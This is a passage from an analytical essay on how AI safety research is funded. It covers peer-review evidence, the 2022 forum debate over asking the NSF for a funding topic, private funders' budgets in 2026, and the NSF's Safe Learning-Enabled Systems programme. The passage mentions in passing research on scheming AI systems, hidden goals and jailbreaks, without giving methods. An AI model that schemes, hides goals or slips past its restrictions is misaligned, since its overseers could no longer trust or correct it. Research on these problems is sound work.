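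The NSF tried another way of choosing projects for two of the Big Ideas. In 2019 it gave 43 teams just under $1 million each for a year, through a type of grant that does not require outside review. The teams then competed before reviewers for up to $5 million more, and nine won. This could suit a field with few experts, because a reviewer who is unsure about a proposal may find it easier to judge a year's work. Nobody has shown that the nine did better than an ordinary panel's choices would have.

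### Longer awards and absent leaders

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, pays biologists to follow their own interests. In the 1990s it appointed them for five-year terms, was lenient at the first review and gave those it dropped time to find other support. The usual NIH grant paid for a specified project over three to five years, and a scientist whose project failed could easily lose the money at renewal. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted the comparison so the groups had similar records before the Hughes appointments.

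Hughes investigators went on to publish 39 per cent more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96 per cent more papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than the least cited of their own earlier work. The increases in both highly cited papers and failures suggest that the scientists took greater risks.

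The Institute may have been good at spotting people who were about to succeed, and its money was generous as well as patient. Prestige is a less likely explanation. A later study by Azoulay and two colleagues found that citations to papers scientists had published before the Institute appointed them rose only slightly and briefly after the appointment, so the Hughes name alone does not seem to bring much attention.

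These results support the longer awards that Stone wants the NSF to make. They are not evidence against expert panels, because the Institute used experts to choose its investigators. But those experts judged people with established records, who are scarce in a young field. An agency could still give long awards to promising newcomers to AI safety, though it would have to accept more mistakes.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay and two other economists, compared the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar specialities whose leaders had lived. After a death, the leader's collaborators published less in the speciality, while papers by people who had never worked with the leader rose by 8.6 per cent. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

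Few of the leaders had been journal editors or members of NIH panels when they died, so most had not been personally blocking rivals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away partly because they expected a poor reception. They were also slower to enter specialities where the leader's close colleagues controlled funding or journals. This weakens the case for drawing a young field's reviewers from one small circle of collaborators, but not the case for panels that include outsiders. The researchers did not test how any panel made decisions.

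### Novel proposals and nearby reviewers

Kevin Boudreau and three colleagues published a more direct test in 2016. A medical school invited proposals for diabetes research and received 150. The researchers removed the applicants' names, randomly assigned each proposal to several of 142 experts, and collected 2,130 evaluations. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its medical keywords had never appeared together in earlier papers.

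Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own speciality, perhaps because they could see flaws that others missed. The experiment did not measure how good the ideas turned out to be, so some of the low scores may have been correct. For a young field, the results weaken the case for review by a general computing panel. Most of the panel would find an alignment proposal unusual, and the one alignment specialist might mark it more harshly than the others marked proposals outside their subjects. In a separate safety competition, every proposal would face roughly the same disadvantage.

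In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li found that NIH reviewers favoured applicants whose work was related to their own, but were also better at telling good proposals from bad in those areas. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. This supports using the few qualified reviewers a young field has, even if they know many of the applicants. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could make such a panel impartial but leave it without the knowledge to judge proposals well.

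### Whether reviewers agree

Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 cancer research applications, following the NIH's procedure. Two reviewers scoring the same application agreed no more closely than two reviewers scoring different applications. All 25 had eventually won NIH funding, so reviewers might still agree well enough about which weak applications to reject while disagreeing about which good ones to fund.

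The best evidence on AI safety proposals comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. It tested whether AI models could judge safety research, which first required measuring how far human experts agreed. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a scheming AI system might invent. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

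Before discussion, two researchers choosing between the same two proposals for a question agreed 53 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49 per cent afterwards. It did seem to help when researchers felt strongly confident, as their revised preferences matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68 per cent of the time, but these cases made up fewer than one in five comparisons.

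Baig and colleagues then kept only strongly confident preferences in which the researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. After limiting how often any proposal could appear, they had 92 pairs, with estimated agreement of 77 per cent. These were the clearest cases, so an ordinary panel would probably agree less often. The best AI model they tested, Fable 5, matched the experts on 60 per cent of these pairs, so AI is still a poor substitute for scarce reviewers.

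In recordings of the discussions, about a third of the disagreements involved someone who had misread the proposal, did not know about earlier work or found the text confusing. An agency could reduce these errors with more reviewers and more time. But 23 per cent of the disagreements came from different expectations about matters such as how future AI systems would behave, and another 21 per cent from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. Adding reviewers would average out those differences without showing who was right.

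The experiment probably understates what a well-run panel could do. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience, came from two organisations and sometimes judged subjects outside their speciality. The model had already filtered the proposals for quality, which left fewer easy rejections. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that each proposal received about ten minutes, including discussion. Even so, the results weaken the case for letting two reviewers' scores decide which safety projects to fund. A programme officer would do better to ask how confident each reviewer is and examine why reviewers disagree.

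### Whether high scores predict good research

Reviewers can disagree about individual proposals and still judge better than chance across thousands of them. Li and Leila Agha tested this in 2015 with more than 130,000 successful NIH applications from 1980 to 2008. After controlling for each applicant's earlier publications, grants, career stage and university, they found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer papers and 14 per cent fewer related patents. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents the study with notes for students.

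This finding is the strongest support for panels, because it suggests that reviewers learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' records. The support is weaker near the funding cut-off. In 2016 Ferric Fang and two colleagues reanalysed the applications that had scored in the top fifth and found that, within this group, scores were a poor guide to later productivity. Neither study could show what the rejected applicants would have achieved with the money.

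The finding also depends on citations being a reasonable measure of success. In established biomedical fields, many researchers can recognise a useful result and build on it. A young field has fewer people to cite good work, and its reviewers have fewer past successes to learn from. Li and Agha's study supports panel review in general, but doesn't show whether panels can predict success in AI safety.

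### Managers and lotteries

An agency could also let one knowledgeable person overrule the reviewers. At ARPA-E, a US energy agency modelled on DARPA, outside experts score proposals but programme directors make their own selections. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that directors tended to prefer proposals on which the experts disagreed, especially if at least one expert was very enthusiastic. The NSF's planned Golden Tickets use a similar idea. In 2020 Goldstein and three colleagues reported that start-ups funded by ARPA-E filed patents at about twice the rate of other clean-energy start-ups, but were not clearly more successful as businesses. Patents are a poor measure of alignment research, though they suit energy companies.

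Between 1990 and 2006, NSF programme officers could make small exploratory grants without outside review. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, assessed the results using citations, interviews and a survey. They judged the programme a success because a minority of its grants led to transformative research. But officers spent only about 0.6 per cent of the agency's research budget on these grants, when they could have spent 5 per cent. Bobronnikov (2017), in *Evaluating a Grant Selection Process for NSF Inspire*, describes a later NSF programme, INSPIRE, in which staff again replaced the outside panel, but applicants first had to win support from more than one directorate.

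These studies weaken the case for funding the proposals with the highest average scores, but they do not show whether a manager would choose better than a panel. ARPA-E's directors had expert reviews to consult, even when they decided against following them. A manager in AI safety would need similar advice, and a badly chosen manager could misdirect the whole programme.

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject unsuitable proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has chosen some exploratory grants this way since 2013. In a 2020 survey of its applicants, 63 per cent of respondents found the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25 per cent did not, though only 39 per cent of those invited replied. The survey did not measure the quality of the research the lottery funded.

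A lottery would reduce the work of scarce reviewers, who would only need to identify acceptable proposals, not rank them. However, applicants could relabel other work as safety research. If 60 of 100 acceptable proposals were ordinary reliability research with "safety" in the title, they would receive about 60 per cent of the awards. Reviewers would therefore have to decide which proposals counted as safety research before the draw. Lotteries have not yet settled how well panel review works, but they could help to do so, because chance would determine which of several similar proposals won. A funder could follow both winners and losers to see what its grants had changed.

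IFP, a Washington think tank, wants agencies to run more experiments of this kind, such as comparing fast grants with ordinary review inside one NSF directorate. It argues that the staff who study funding need the authority to require such trials, which would matter for the NSF's new Office of Metascience.

### From biomedicine to AI

Changing direction probably costs less in computing than in biology. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A computer scientist who moves from testing image software to testing language models can keep many of the same tools, although access to the most capable models may be a new expense. The fourfold figure is therefore more likely too high than too low for AI safety.

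*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows scientists through the rise of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Those who stayed closest to their earlier work received fewer citations than others who published on the same topic, in the same year and at the same venue. Researchers in a fast-changing field may therefore have reasons to change direction even without a grant. But deep learning offered academic recognition and highly paid jobs, and a funder cannot assume that AI safety will offer as much to a professor whose expertise is in another field.

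Reviewers in computing also disagree. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. A larger trial in 2021 gave similar results. A panel judging research plans in a much smaller field would probably find agreement harder, because the NeurIPS reviewers had finished papers to read and machine learning had thousands of qualified experts.

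Citation counts are less suited to judging AI safety research. A paper on blurred photographs may be useful immediately to hundreds of engineers, while a method for detecting hidden goals may matter mainly for systems that do not exist yet. The Hughes study and Li and Agha's both rely heavily on citation counts, and an agency that used the same measure to judge AI safety grants could reward the research closest to ordinary product development.

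*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) shows that even doctoral students, who have not yet built a laboratory or a reputation in another subject, face obstacles when they change discipline. Applicants who tried to change were less likely to win a doctoral place, and those who enrolled were less likely to graduate. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. If the same holds in AI safety, the number of students a programme can bring in will depend partly on how many established safety researchers are available to recommend them.

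## The 2022 dispute over asking the National Science Foundation to fund AI safety

On December 13, 2021, the NSF asked the public to suggest topics for its Convergence Accelerator, the programme that had made the 43 one-year awards in 2019. The Accelerator pays teams from several disciplines, often with partners in companies or charities, to turn research into something people can use. Anyone could reply through an online form by February 28, 2022. Respondents had to explain what social need their topic would meet, who would work on it and what a team could deliver in three years. The NSF planned to talk to up to 12 of them, pay for workshops on promising ideas and then choose the topics for 2023.

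On January 20, 2022, Evan Murphy asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, to help persuade the NSF to choose AI safety as a funding topic. In *Action*, Murphy (2022) offered to coordinate the replies and quoted an email from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist with NSF funding for research on disinformation. She wrote that a group of researchers had answered an earlier call together, and that this had led the NSF to choose disinformation as one of its two topics for 2021. The topic received $9 million, or about $750,000 for each of the 12 teams in its first phase. Her email is only one participant's account of why the NSF chose disinformation. Other parts of the government were also working against misinformation then, so the agency may have needed little persuading.

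### What supporters hoped to gain

Murphy thought the NSF might add millions of dollars to AI safety funding in 2023. Dori-Hacohen cared more about the funding's indirect effects. Researchers who saw the call might learn about AI safety, move some of their work into it, and stay after the grants ended. She thought even a failed attempt could help, because the NSF staff who read the replies have great influence over their fields and might come to see the subject as important.

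Other readers expected NSF funding to matter more for the status it gave AI safety than for the money. Private donors paid for almost all research in the field at the time, and an NSF grant would make the subject respectable to university colleagues and government officials. This hope was reasonable, because a professor who can defend a subject to colleagues can also take on students and recommend them, and the field was short of such professors. It was less realistic to hope for researchers from distant fields, since Myers found that targeted calls mostly draw scientists whose work is already close to the topic.

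Murphy also pointed out that the government had already written about the problem. Through the NSF's call, he found a 2019 federal plan for AI research, which covers areas that industry is unlikely to address on its own, according to Lewis-Burke Associates' *Trump Administration Publishes Updates to National AI R&D Strategy*. Murphy was heartened that the chapter on safety and security, one of the plan's eight strategies, discusses goals that programmers specify wrongly and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". But long-term safety gets only a short passage at the end of the chapter, and most of the examples of current federal work involve self-driving cars or protecting AI systems from attackers. The chapter is broad enough that almost anyone working on reliable software could have quoted it in a proposal, including an applicant who wanted to study hidden goals.

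Some people in the field thought talking to governments about AI could do more harm than good. Murphy quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, who had written two months earlier that he could easily see such attempts backfiring. Murphy replied that a request for research grants was unlikely to have much direct effect on policy or regulation.

### Work that only looks like safety research

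The first reply came from Larks, a pseudonymous writer known for an annual review of AI safety charities. Larks wrote that at least four large private funders already used experts in the field to find and judge proposals. These funders had simple forms, made quick decisions, and were struggling to find enough good applicants, while the NSF would take more than six months and might then reject the proposal. Larks therefore expected many of the best safety researchers to stay with private donors, and the NSF's money to go largely to academics in related fields who could "reframe their research" as safety. Reviewers with impressive qualifications might not understand the problem well enough to notice.

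Larks predicted that researchers would relabel other work as AI safety and dilute the field, as happened to some extent in nanotechnology. The prediction is plausible because it does not require dishonesty, since a researcher who makes image software more reliable can sincerely call that safety.

Murphy accepted that the NSF would waste some money but thought the chance of more good research was worth it. Larks agreed that NSF grants could raise the field's prestige, but first wanted to know how accurately the idea would reach the people making the grants.

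Some safety researchers have since drawn the opposite conclusion from the same worry. They expect governments to fund AI safety anyway, and they think officials will learn what the subject is from the first proposals, which other people will write if the experts don't take part. This argument is more persuasive now than it would have been in 2022, when the NSF had no AI safety programme for experts to improve.

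### Was there already enough money?

Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong and had helped award private grants for AI safety, wrote on January 21 that NSF involvement was "likely net-negative for the world". Murphy asked why, and on January 26 Habryka posted five reasons in what he called "a very very rough outline".

He first argued that the field had so much money that even a substantial contribution from the NSF would not increase the total by much. Larks had already noted that the NSF spent about $8.5 billion a year and that this programme had only $12.5 million. Larks thought it unlikely that anyone could get the agency to spend even 2 per cent of its budget, or $170 million, on AI safety in 2023. Larks was also fairly confident that private donors could fund $170 million worth of good proposals if researchers somehow produced that many.

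The realistic sum was much smaller. If AI safety had done as well as disinformation, it would have received $9 million, about a tenth of 1 per cent of the NSF's budget. Whether that was a lot for the field depends on which spending is counted. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Another $9 million would have increased that by between 18 and 90 per cent. But *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 dataset of grants and other events in the field, puts technical safety spending by Open Philanthropy alone at $81.7 million in 2021, and $9 million would have been 11 per cent of that. Habryka was roughly right about the size of the contribution, though it would have mattered more to universities than to the field as a whole.

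Murphy warned that the funding surplus might not last, because new training programmes could produce more researchers than donors could support. Habryka saw no substantial probability of it ending within a few years. Larks thought that if the big donors all withdrew, it would probably be because they had found good arguments against funding AI safety. Ten months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed because it had misused its customers' deposits, which had nothing to do with the case for AI safety. Its charitable fund had given AI safety an estimated $32 million between February and August 2022. The payments stopped, and some recipients had to return money. Public grants of $9 million would have given researchers only limited protection from such a shock.

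### Regret, derailment, enemies and an arms race

Habryka also wrote that he had talked to several people who had taken government money, including from the NSF. He thought all of them regretted it, and said they had found that it strongly distorted their research. He did not say who they were, how many there were or what had gone wrong. Dori-Hacohen, the only NSF grantee whose opinion appears in the thread, wanted more NSF money for the field.

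Part of the regret may have been about paperwork. In a 2015 survey of American astronomers and psychologists, Ted and Courtney von Hippel found that a federal proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours on average and colleagues another 55. At the NSF's recent success rate of 18 per cent, that comes to about 950 hours per award. Distortion is harder to assess. It probably starts when applicants decide what a panel would like, since grantees have so much freedom after an award.

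Habryka's third reason was that bodies such as the NSF had derailed several fields by distorting researchers' incentives. He named nanotechnology and said he had studied other, seemingly similar subfields, but he gave no evidence for any of them in the thread. The nanotechnology example is weaker than he made it sound, since Drexler's programme had almost no federal support to lose. Alignment researchers could lose control of their field's name, as Drexler did, but unlike him, they had rich donors who already understood their work and would keep paying for it whatever the NSF called AI safety.

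Habryka also expected the NSF's involvement to attract "adversarial actors", whom he did not identify, who would be distracting and possibly disruptive. The disinformation topic that Dori-Hacohen had cited as a model later attracted powerful adversaries. In February 2024 a House subcommittee led by Republican Jim Jordan subpoenaed the agency for records on its misinformation grants, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). Hours earlier the subcommittee had published a report accusing the NSF of paying for censorship tools. The College Fix's *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media* traces the grants to the Convergence Accelerator and lists MIT and the universities of Michigan and Wisconsin among the institutions named in the report. Democrats on the House science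 committee called the report part of a year-long campaign to intimidate scientists, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (2024).

This is the best evidence for any of Habryka's reasons, although it appeared two years after he wrote. Disinformation research was an unusually easy target because it concerns what people may say in public. A study of the circuits inside a language model would annoy fewer politicians, but a study of which political questions a chatbot should refuse to answer might annoy just as many. Congress also has more power over a federal grant than over a private one.

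Habryka's last reason was his worry that the prestige supporters hoped for would make an arms race more likely, because respected research on the dangers of very capable AI would also draw attention to its power. He thought it plausible that publishing *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, had been quite bad for the world, though he said he was still confused about the question. An NSF topic would have added very little to any such race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before the Accelerator's 2023 grants could have begun, and it made the power of AI obvious to far more people than any research programme could. It is also hard to worry equally about prestige and dilution, since diluted research, such as papers on blurred photographs, would not persuade many generals that AI wins wars.

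### A narrower request

As a compromise, Murphy had suggested on January 22 asking the NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the individual parts of a neural network do. He had in mind work like the *Circuits* series of papers, which began in 2020. Murphy wrote that most alignment researchers seemed to find this work useful, and that concrete experiments might be less likely to drift than theory. Neither Larks nor Habryka took up the idea in the thread.

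Asking for interpretability research was a good answer to Larks, because a reviewer with no opinion about future AI can still check whether a proposal involves looking inside a model. It also suited the Accelerator, which wanted results after three years. But the NSF would have had to word the call carefully. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that a search for papers with the word "interpretability" returned almost all of general machine learning, so its final count uses narrower terms. A call for "interpretability" could have attracted just as wide a range of applicants.

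By the narrower count, the number of papers rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. The same dataset contains only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, so most of the money for that growth presumably came from companies and general research budgets. Interpretability became popular without an NSF topic, though one might have brought professors into the field sooner.

Another reader of Murphy's post worried that if AI safety entered universities too early, researchers would settle on its current ideas and be slow to accept better ones. A funding call limited to a single method would make that more likely.

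In March 2023 the NSF announced the Accelerator's new topics, which were fair access to clean water, chemical sensors and designs inspired by nature. AI appears in the announcement only as a tool for these subjects. The announcement does not discuss the topics the agency turned down, so it doesn't show how close AI safety came to being chosen. The NSF first funded AI safety that year through a separate programme.

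### Why taxpayers might pay

The people in the thread argued about one small programme and said little about why the public should pay for AI safety research at all. Economists would start with the incentives of AI companies. A company that finds a way to detect hidden goals in AI models pays the full cost of the research. If it publishes the method, its competitors can use it for free, and most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes the trade-off in terms of computing power. A chip used for safety research cannot serve customers or help build the next model.

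Companies still pay for some safety research, because customers want reliable products and scandals are expensive. Gaps should appear where a method would help everyone a little but no one company much. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) looked for such gaps by sorting the companies' papers by subject. It lists nine papers on safety evaluations, three on honest AI, two on designing systems to be safe from the start, and none on the safety of many AI systems interacting. It recommends that outside funders consider funding different research from the companies, partly to avoid duplication.

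But the gaps can close quickly. By August 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the British government agency ARIA and two other funders had jointly offered up to $10 million for research on interacting AI systems, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). A science agency moving at its usual pace could easily start funding an area after the gap has closed.

Supporters of public funding also want researchers who do not depend on AI companies. A scientist paid by a company has a reason not to look too hard for problems that would delay its products. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a page from a private fund, adds that the companies support established researchers but do not focus on training newcomers, and that universities and non-profits may be better at training them. A science agency probably has its clearest advantage in training, since so much of its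 money already supports graduate students.

Public money could also make the field less dependent on its largest donor, Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* explains that its main funding partner is badly placed to support some areas and organisations, and that outside donors can typically find opportunities there two to five times as cost-effective as that partner's marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient was recruiting donors when it gave this estimate, so it had a reason to make the opportunities sound attractive.

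Governments also have their own interests when they fund research. A professor with an NSF grant does not have to please OpenAI, but political appointees now review the agency's calls for proposals and its awards, and the government wants American AI companies to stay ahead of foreign competitors.

The best-known proposal for more money came from 25 academics, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), they called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI papers were about safety, and argued that bigger models and more computing power would not solve safety problems without dedicated research.

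For the NSF, a third of the AI total in its 2025 plan would be about $322 million, 16 times the size of a $20 million programme. However, Bengio and colleagues included work on reducing bias and on making AI systems reliable in new situations, as well as work on deception and loss of control. The NSF already funds a good deal of the first two, so it could reach part of the one-third target by reclassifying existing grants, much as agencies did with nanotechnology. The proposal also does not specify who should distribute the money. Besides grants, Bengio and colleagues suggested prizes and advance commitments to buy successful inventions, both of which a government could offer without a science agency.

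### Who pays for AI safety in 2026

Habryka's claim that the field has plenty of money is much more accurate in 2026 than when he made it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

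Manifund, a website where donors and researchers arrange grants in public, keeps a list of the main private funders:

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funder backed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $200 million |
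| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in Britain and Sweden | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund backed by Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent grants | $15 million | $40 million |
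| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | Small and early-stage grants | $7 million | $33 million |
| Total | | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

These totals are rough. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and the 2026 figures include targets that the funders may miss. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Much of the money goes to policy work, training and forecasting rather than research, and the $409 million for Coefficient includes a fund that pays for work on other global catastrophes.

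Even if the 2026 total is a third too high, private donors will have given over $1.2 billion. The $9 million that an Accelerator topic might have brought in is about 0.5 per cent of the expected total. The $170 million that Larks thought out of reach for the NSF is about 9 per cent, and only slightly more than Coefficient's largest single AI safety grant, which gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

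The money comes from few people. Coefficient accounts for 54 per cent of the expected total, and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also contributes to two of the other funds. If he and Tuna lost interest or their fortune, the field could suffer a much bigger shock than FTX caused. The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest source, gets its wealth from a company whose models safety researchers need to examine. To avoid a similar conflict between its policy grants and its investments in AI and biosecurity companies, Coefficient now gives its shares in those companies to a malaria charity by default.

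*A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this is true only of the grants its compiler listed individually, which total about $335 million for 2024 to mid-2026. Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 total $519 million. The dataset lists $159 million from Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million from ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from the NSF and $19.7 million from Australia. Together these come to about $309 million over several years, less than Coefficient committed in August 2026. Governments have become important funders of AI safety, but they still give much less than private donors.

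The companies probably spend a great deal on safety too, but nobody outside them knows how much. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that everyone working on safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that is 300 people, and each costs $1 million a year, the total would be $300 million, and computing could raise it several times over. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers the companies' publications instead, but companies choose what to publish, and they keep some safety work secret for good reasons.

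Companies' promises are a poor guide to their spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people, but in May 2024 it disbanded the team in charge. The companies' support for outside researchers is easier to trace and has been modest. Eleven recipients shared just over $5 million from the companies' joint fund, which now seems to be winding down, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Nvidia has promised more, with computing time worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain.

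### Money that does not reach everyone

AI safety funders now have plenty of money but too few people to give it away. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, says that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. If Coefficient hires one person fewer, that money usually isn't given out for another year. Manifund estimates that the funders in the table have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million they expect to give in 2026.

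One reader found this puzzling and named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that such groups may want money from other donors, have plans that fall below Coefficient's standard, or be waiting for somebody to have time to assess them. Good organisations can therefore lack funding even when their field has plenty of money.

This changes the argument about the NSF in a way neither side foresaw in 2022. The agency's money would add little, but its programme officers, volunteer reviewers and system for handling thousands of proposals could help a field that lacks people to judge proposals, if the reviewers know enough about safety. Larks doubted they would, and evidence that even safety specialists rarely agree about proposals suggests that this kind of judgement is hard to find anywhere.

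Habryka has tried to solve the problem privately. In July 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, in which part-time evaluators recommend grants for several donors at once. Its first round was due to distribute about $45 million, and he hopes to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. Coefficient can already move faster than that when it chooses to. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute.

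University researchers have fewer choices. Of the large private funders, Schmidt Sciences concentrates most on academic research, and it expects to give $20 million for AI safety in 2026. By November it had not announced winners for any of its three 2026 competitions, although it had promised decisions on two of them by the end of the summer. A professor who needs a grant to support doctoral students may therefore wait as long for a private foundation as for the NSF. A $20 million NSF programme would equal Schmidt Sciences' planned spending on AI safety for the year.

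## The National Science Foundation's first AI safety programme, 2023–2024

The NSF has already run an AI safety programme of that size. In February 2023, a month before it announced the Accelerator topics that left AI safety out, the agency posted a call for proposals named Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a car that uses a neural network to spot pedestrians. The NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. A supporter who announced the call to other safety researchers wrote that it followed a year of negotiation. The talks must therefore have begun around the time that Murphy, Larks and Habryka were debating whether anyone should approach the agency.

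NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $10 million in each of two fiscal years, with deadlines on May 26, 2023 and January 16, 2024. At each deadline the agency expected to fund up to five "foundation" projects, with a limit of $800,000 each over three years, and up to four "synergy" projects, with a limit of $1.5 million each over four years. Nine awards at those limits add up to $10 million, so the whole programme would make about 18 awards, roughly half the number that $20 million would fund at the NSF's average grant size. Universities and non-profit research organisations in the United States could apply, but companies could not.

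Applicants had to state in plain English what "safe" meant for their whole system, because a car with an accurate pedestrian detector is still unsafe if it brakes too late. They also had to list their assumptions about the system's surroundings, propose a technique for establishing how safe the system was, and plan a rigorous test of that technique. NSF staff would return any proposal that lacked a required section, and any synergy proposal that didn't include an experiment on a real system.

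One winning project came from the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University. Its abstract, reproduced by the commercial grant listing FindGrants, defines safety as avoiding hazards such as collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. The researchers planned to develop a formal language for stating safety requirements that account for uncertain surroundings, then write software to check whether a neural network met them. The software would give both a yes-or-no answer and a numerical measure of safety. They also planned to test the methods on small self-driving cars.

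The call also addressed alignment researchers' concerns. Among the behaviours that developers must prevent, the NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", a fair description of the alignment problem. It also wrote that safety may require reverse-engineering the internal logic of learned models, which is close to the interpretability research that Murphy had suggested as a compromise. Models that serve as a base for many other products were eligible, so applicants could propose work on chatbots.

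### What Open Philanthropy got for $5 million

Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the total. The supporter who announced the call said it would not have existed without this money. A private partner can also bargain over a call's wording before the agency publishes it. The NSF said the programme built on the joint goals of all three organisations, but nobody has published who wrote which part of the call.

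The partners had less power once proposals arrived, because NSF ran the review and chose the winners. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. But they could observe the review and read the proposals, the unsigned reviews and the panels' summaries, and NSF promised them information from the grantees' annual and final reports. This access was valuable because a private funder could use it to find professors interested in safety, including rejected applicants it could fund on its own.

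A donor who gives $5 million towards a $20 million programme and helps to define it gains influence over $15 million of public money. Taxpayers might reasonably object, but this influence also partly answers Larks and Habryka, who feared that the NSF would define AI safety without people who understood it. The private share is much smaller in a newer partnership. *Astera Partnering with the National Science Foundation to Support Open Science* (Moss, 2026) describes a network of automated laboratories on which the NSF will spend $380 million. The Astera Institute will add up to $20 million and help the laboratories share their research openly, so its influence is mainly on how the grantees publish.

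### Work the NSF would not fund

The NSF excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly "as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety". For example, a proposal that promised only to raise a pedestrian detector's score on the usual test images would have been ineligible, even though better detection prevents crashes.

Safety researchers disagreed about how far this rule went. Many of them worry that research which makes AI more capable will bring dangerous systems sooner, and the supporter who announced the call thought the rule excluded safety research that would also make AI much more capable. Another forum reader replied that it excluded only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent. In that reader's view, the NSF could still fund a project that made a model more aware of its own situation, or one whose insights into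 how models work were more useful for building them than for making them safe.

The narrower reading fits the wording better, because the NSF asked how a project would produce safety, not what else people might do with the results. The rule was still a reasonable defence against crude relabelling of other work as safety research. But a proposal on recognising blurred photographs would have had a good chance of funding, since the agency counted robustness and reliability under uncertainty as kinds of safety.

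The agency also excluded research on protecting systems from adversaries. This ruled out work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, which have since become a major concern for AI companies. The boundary was not always obvious. A project at the University of Virginia had "adversarial" in its title, but its adversary was a computer program that generates rare traffic situations to find faults in driving software.

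### The awards

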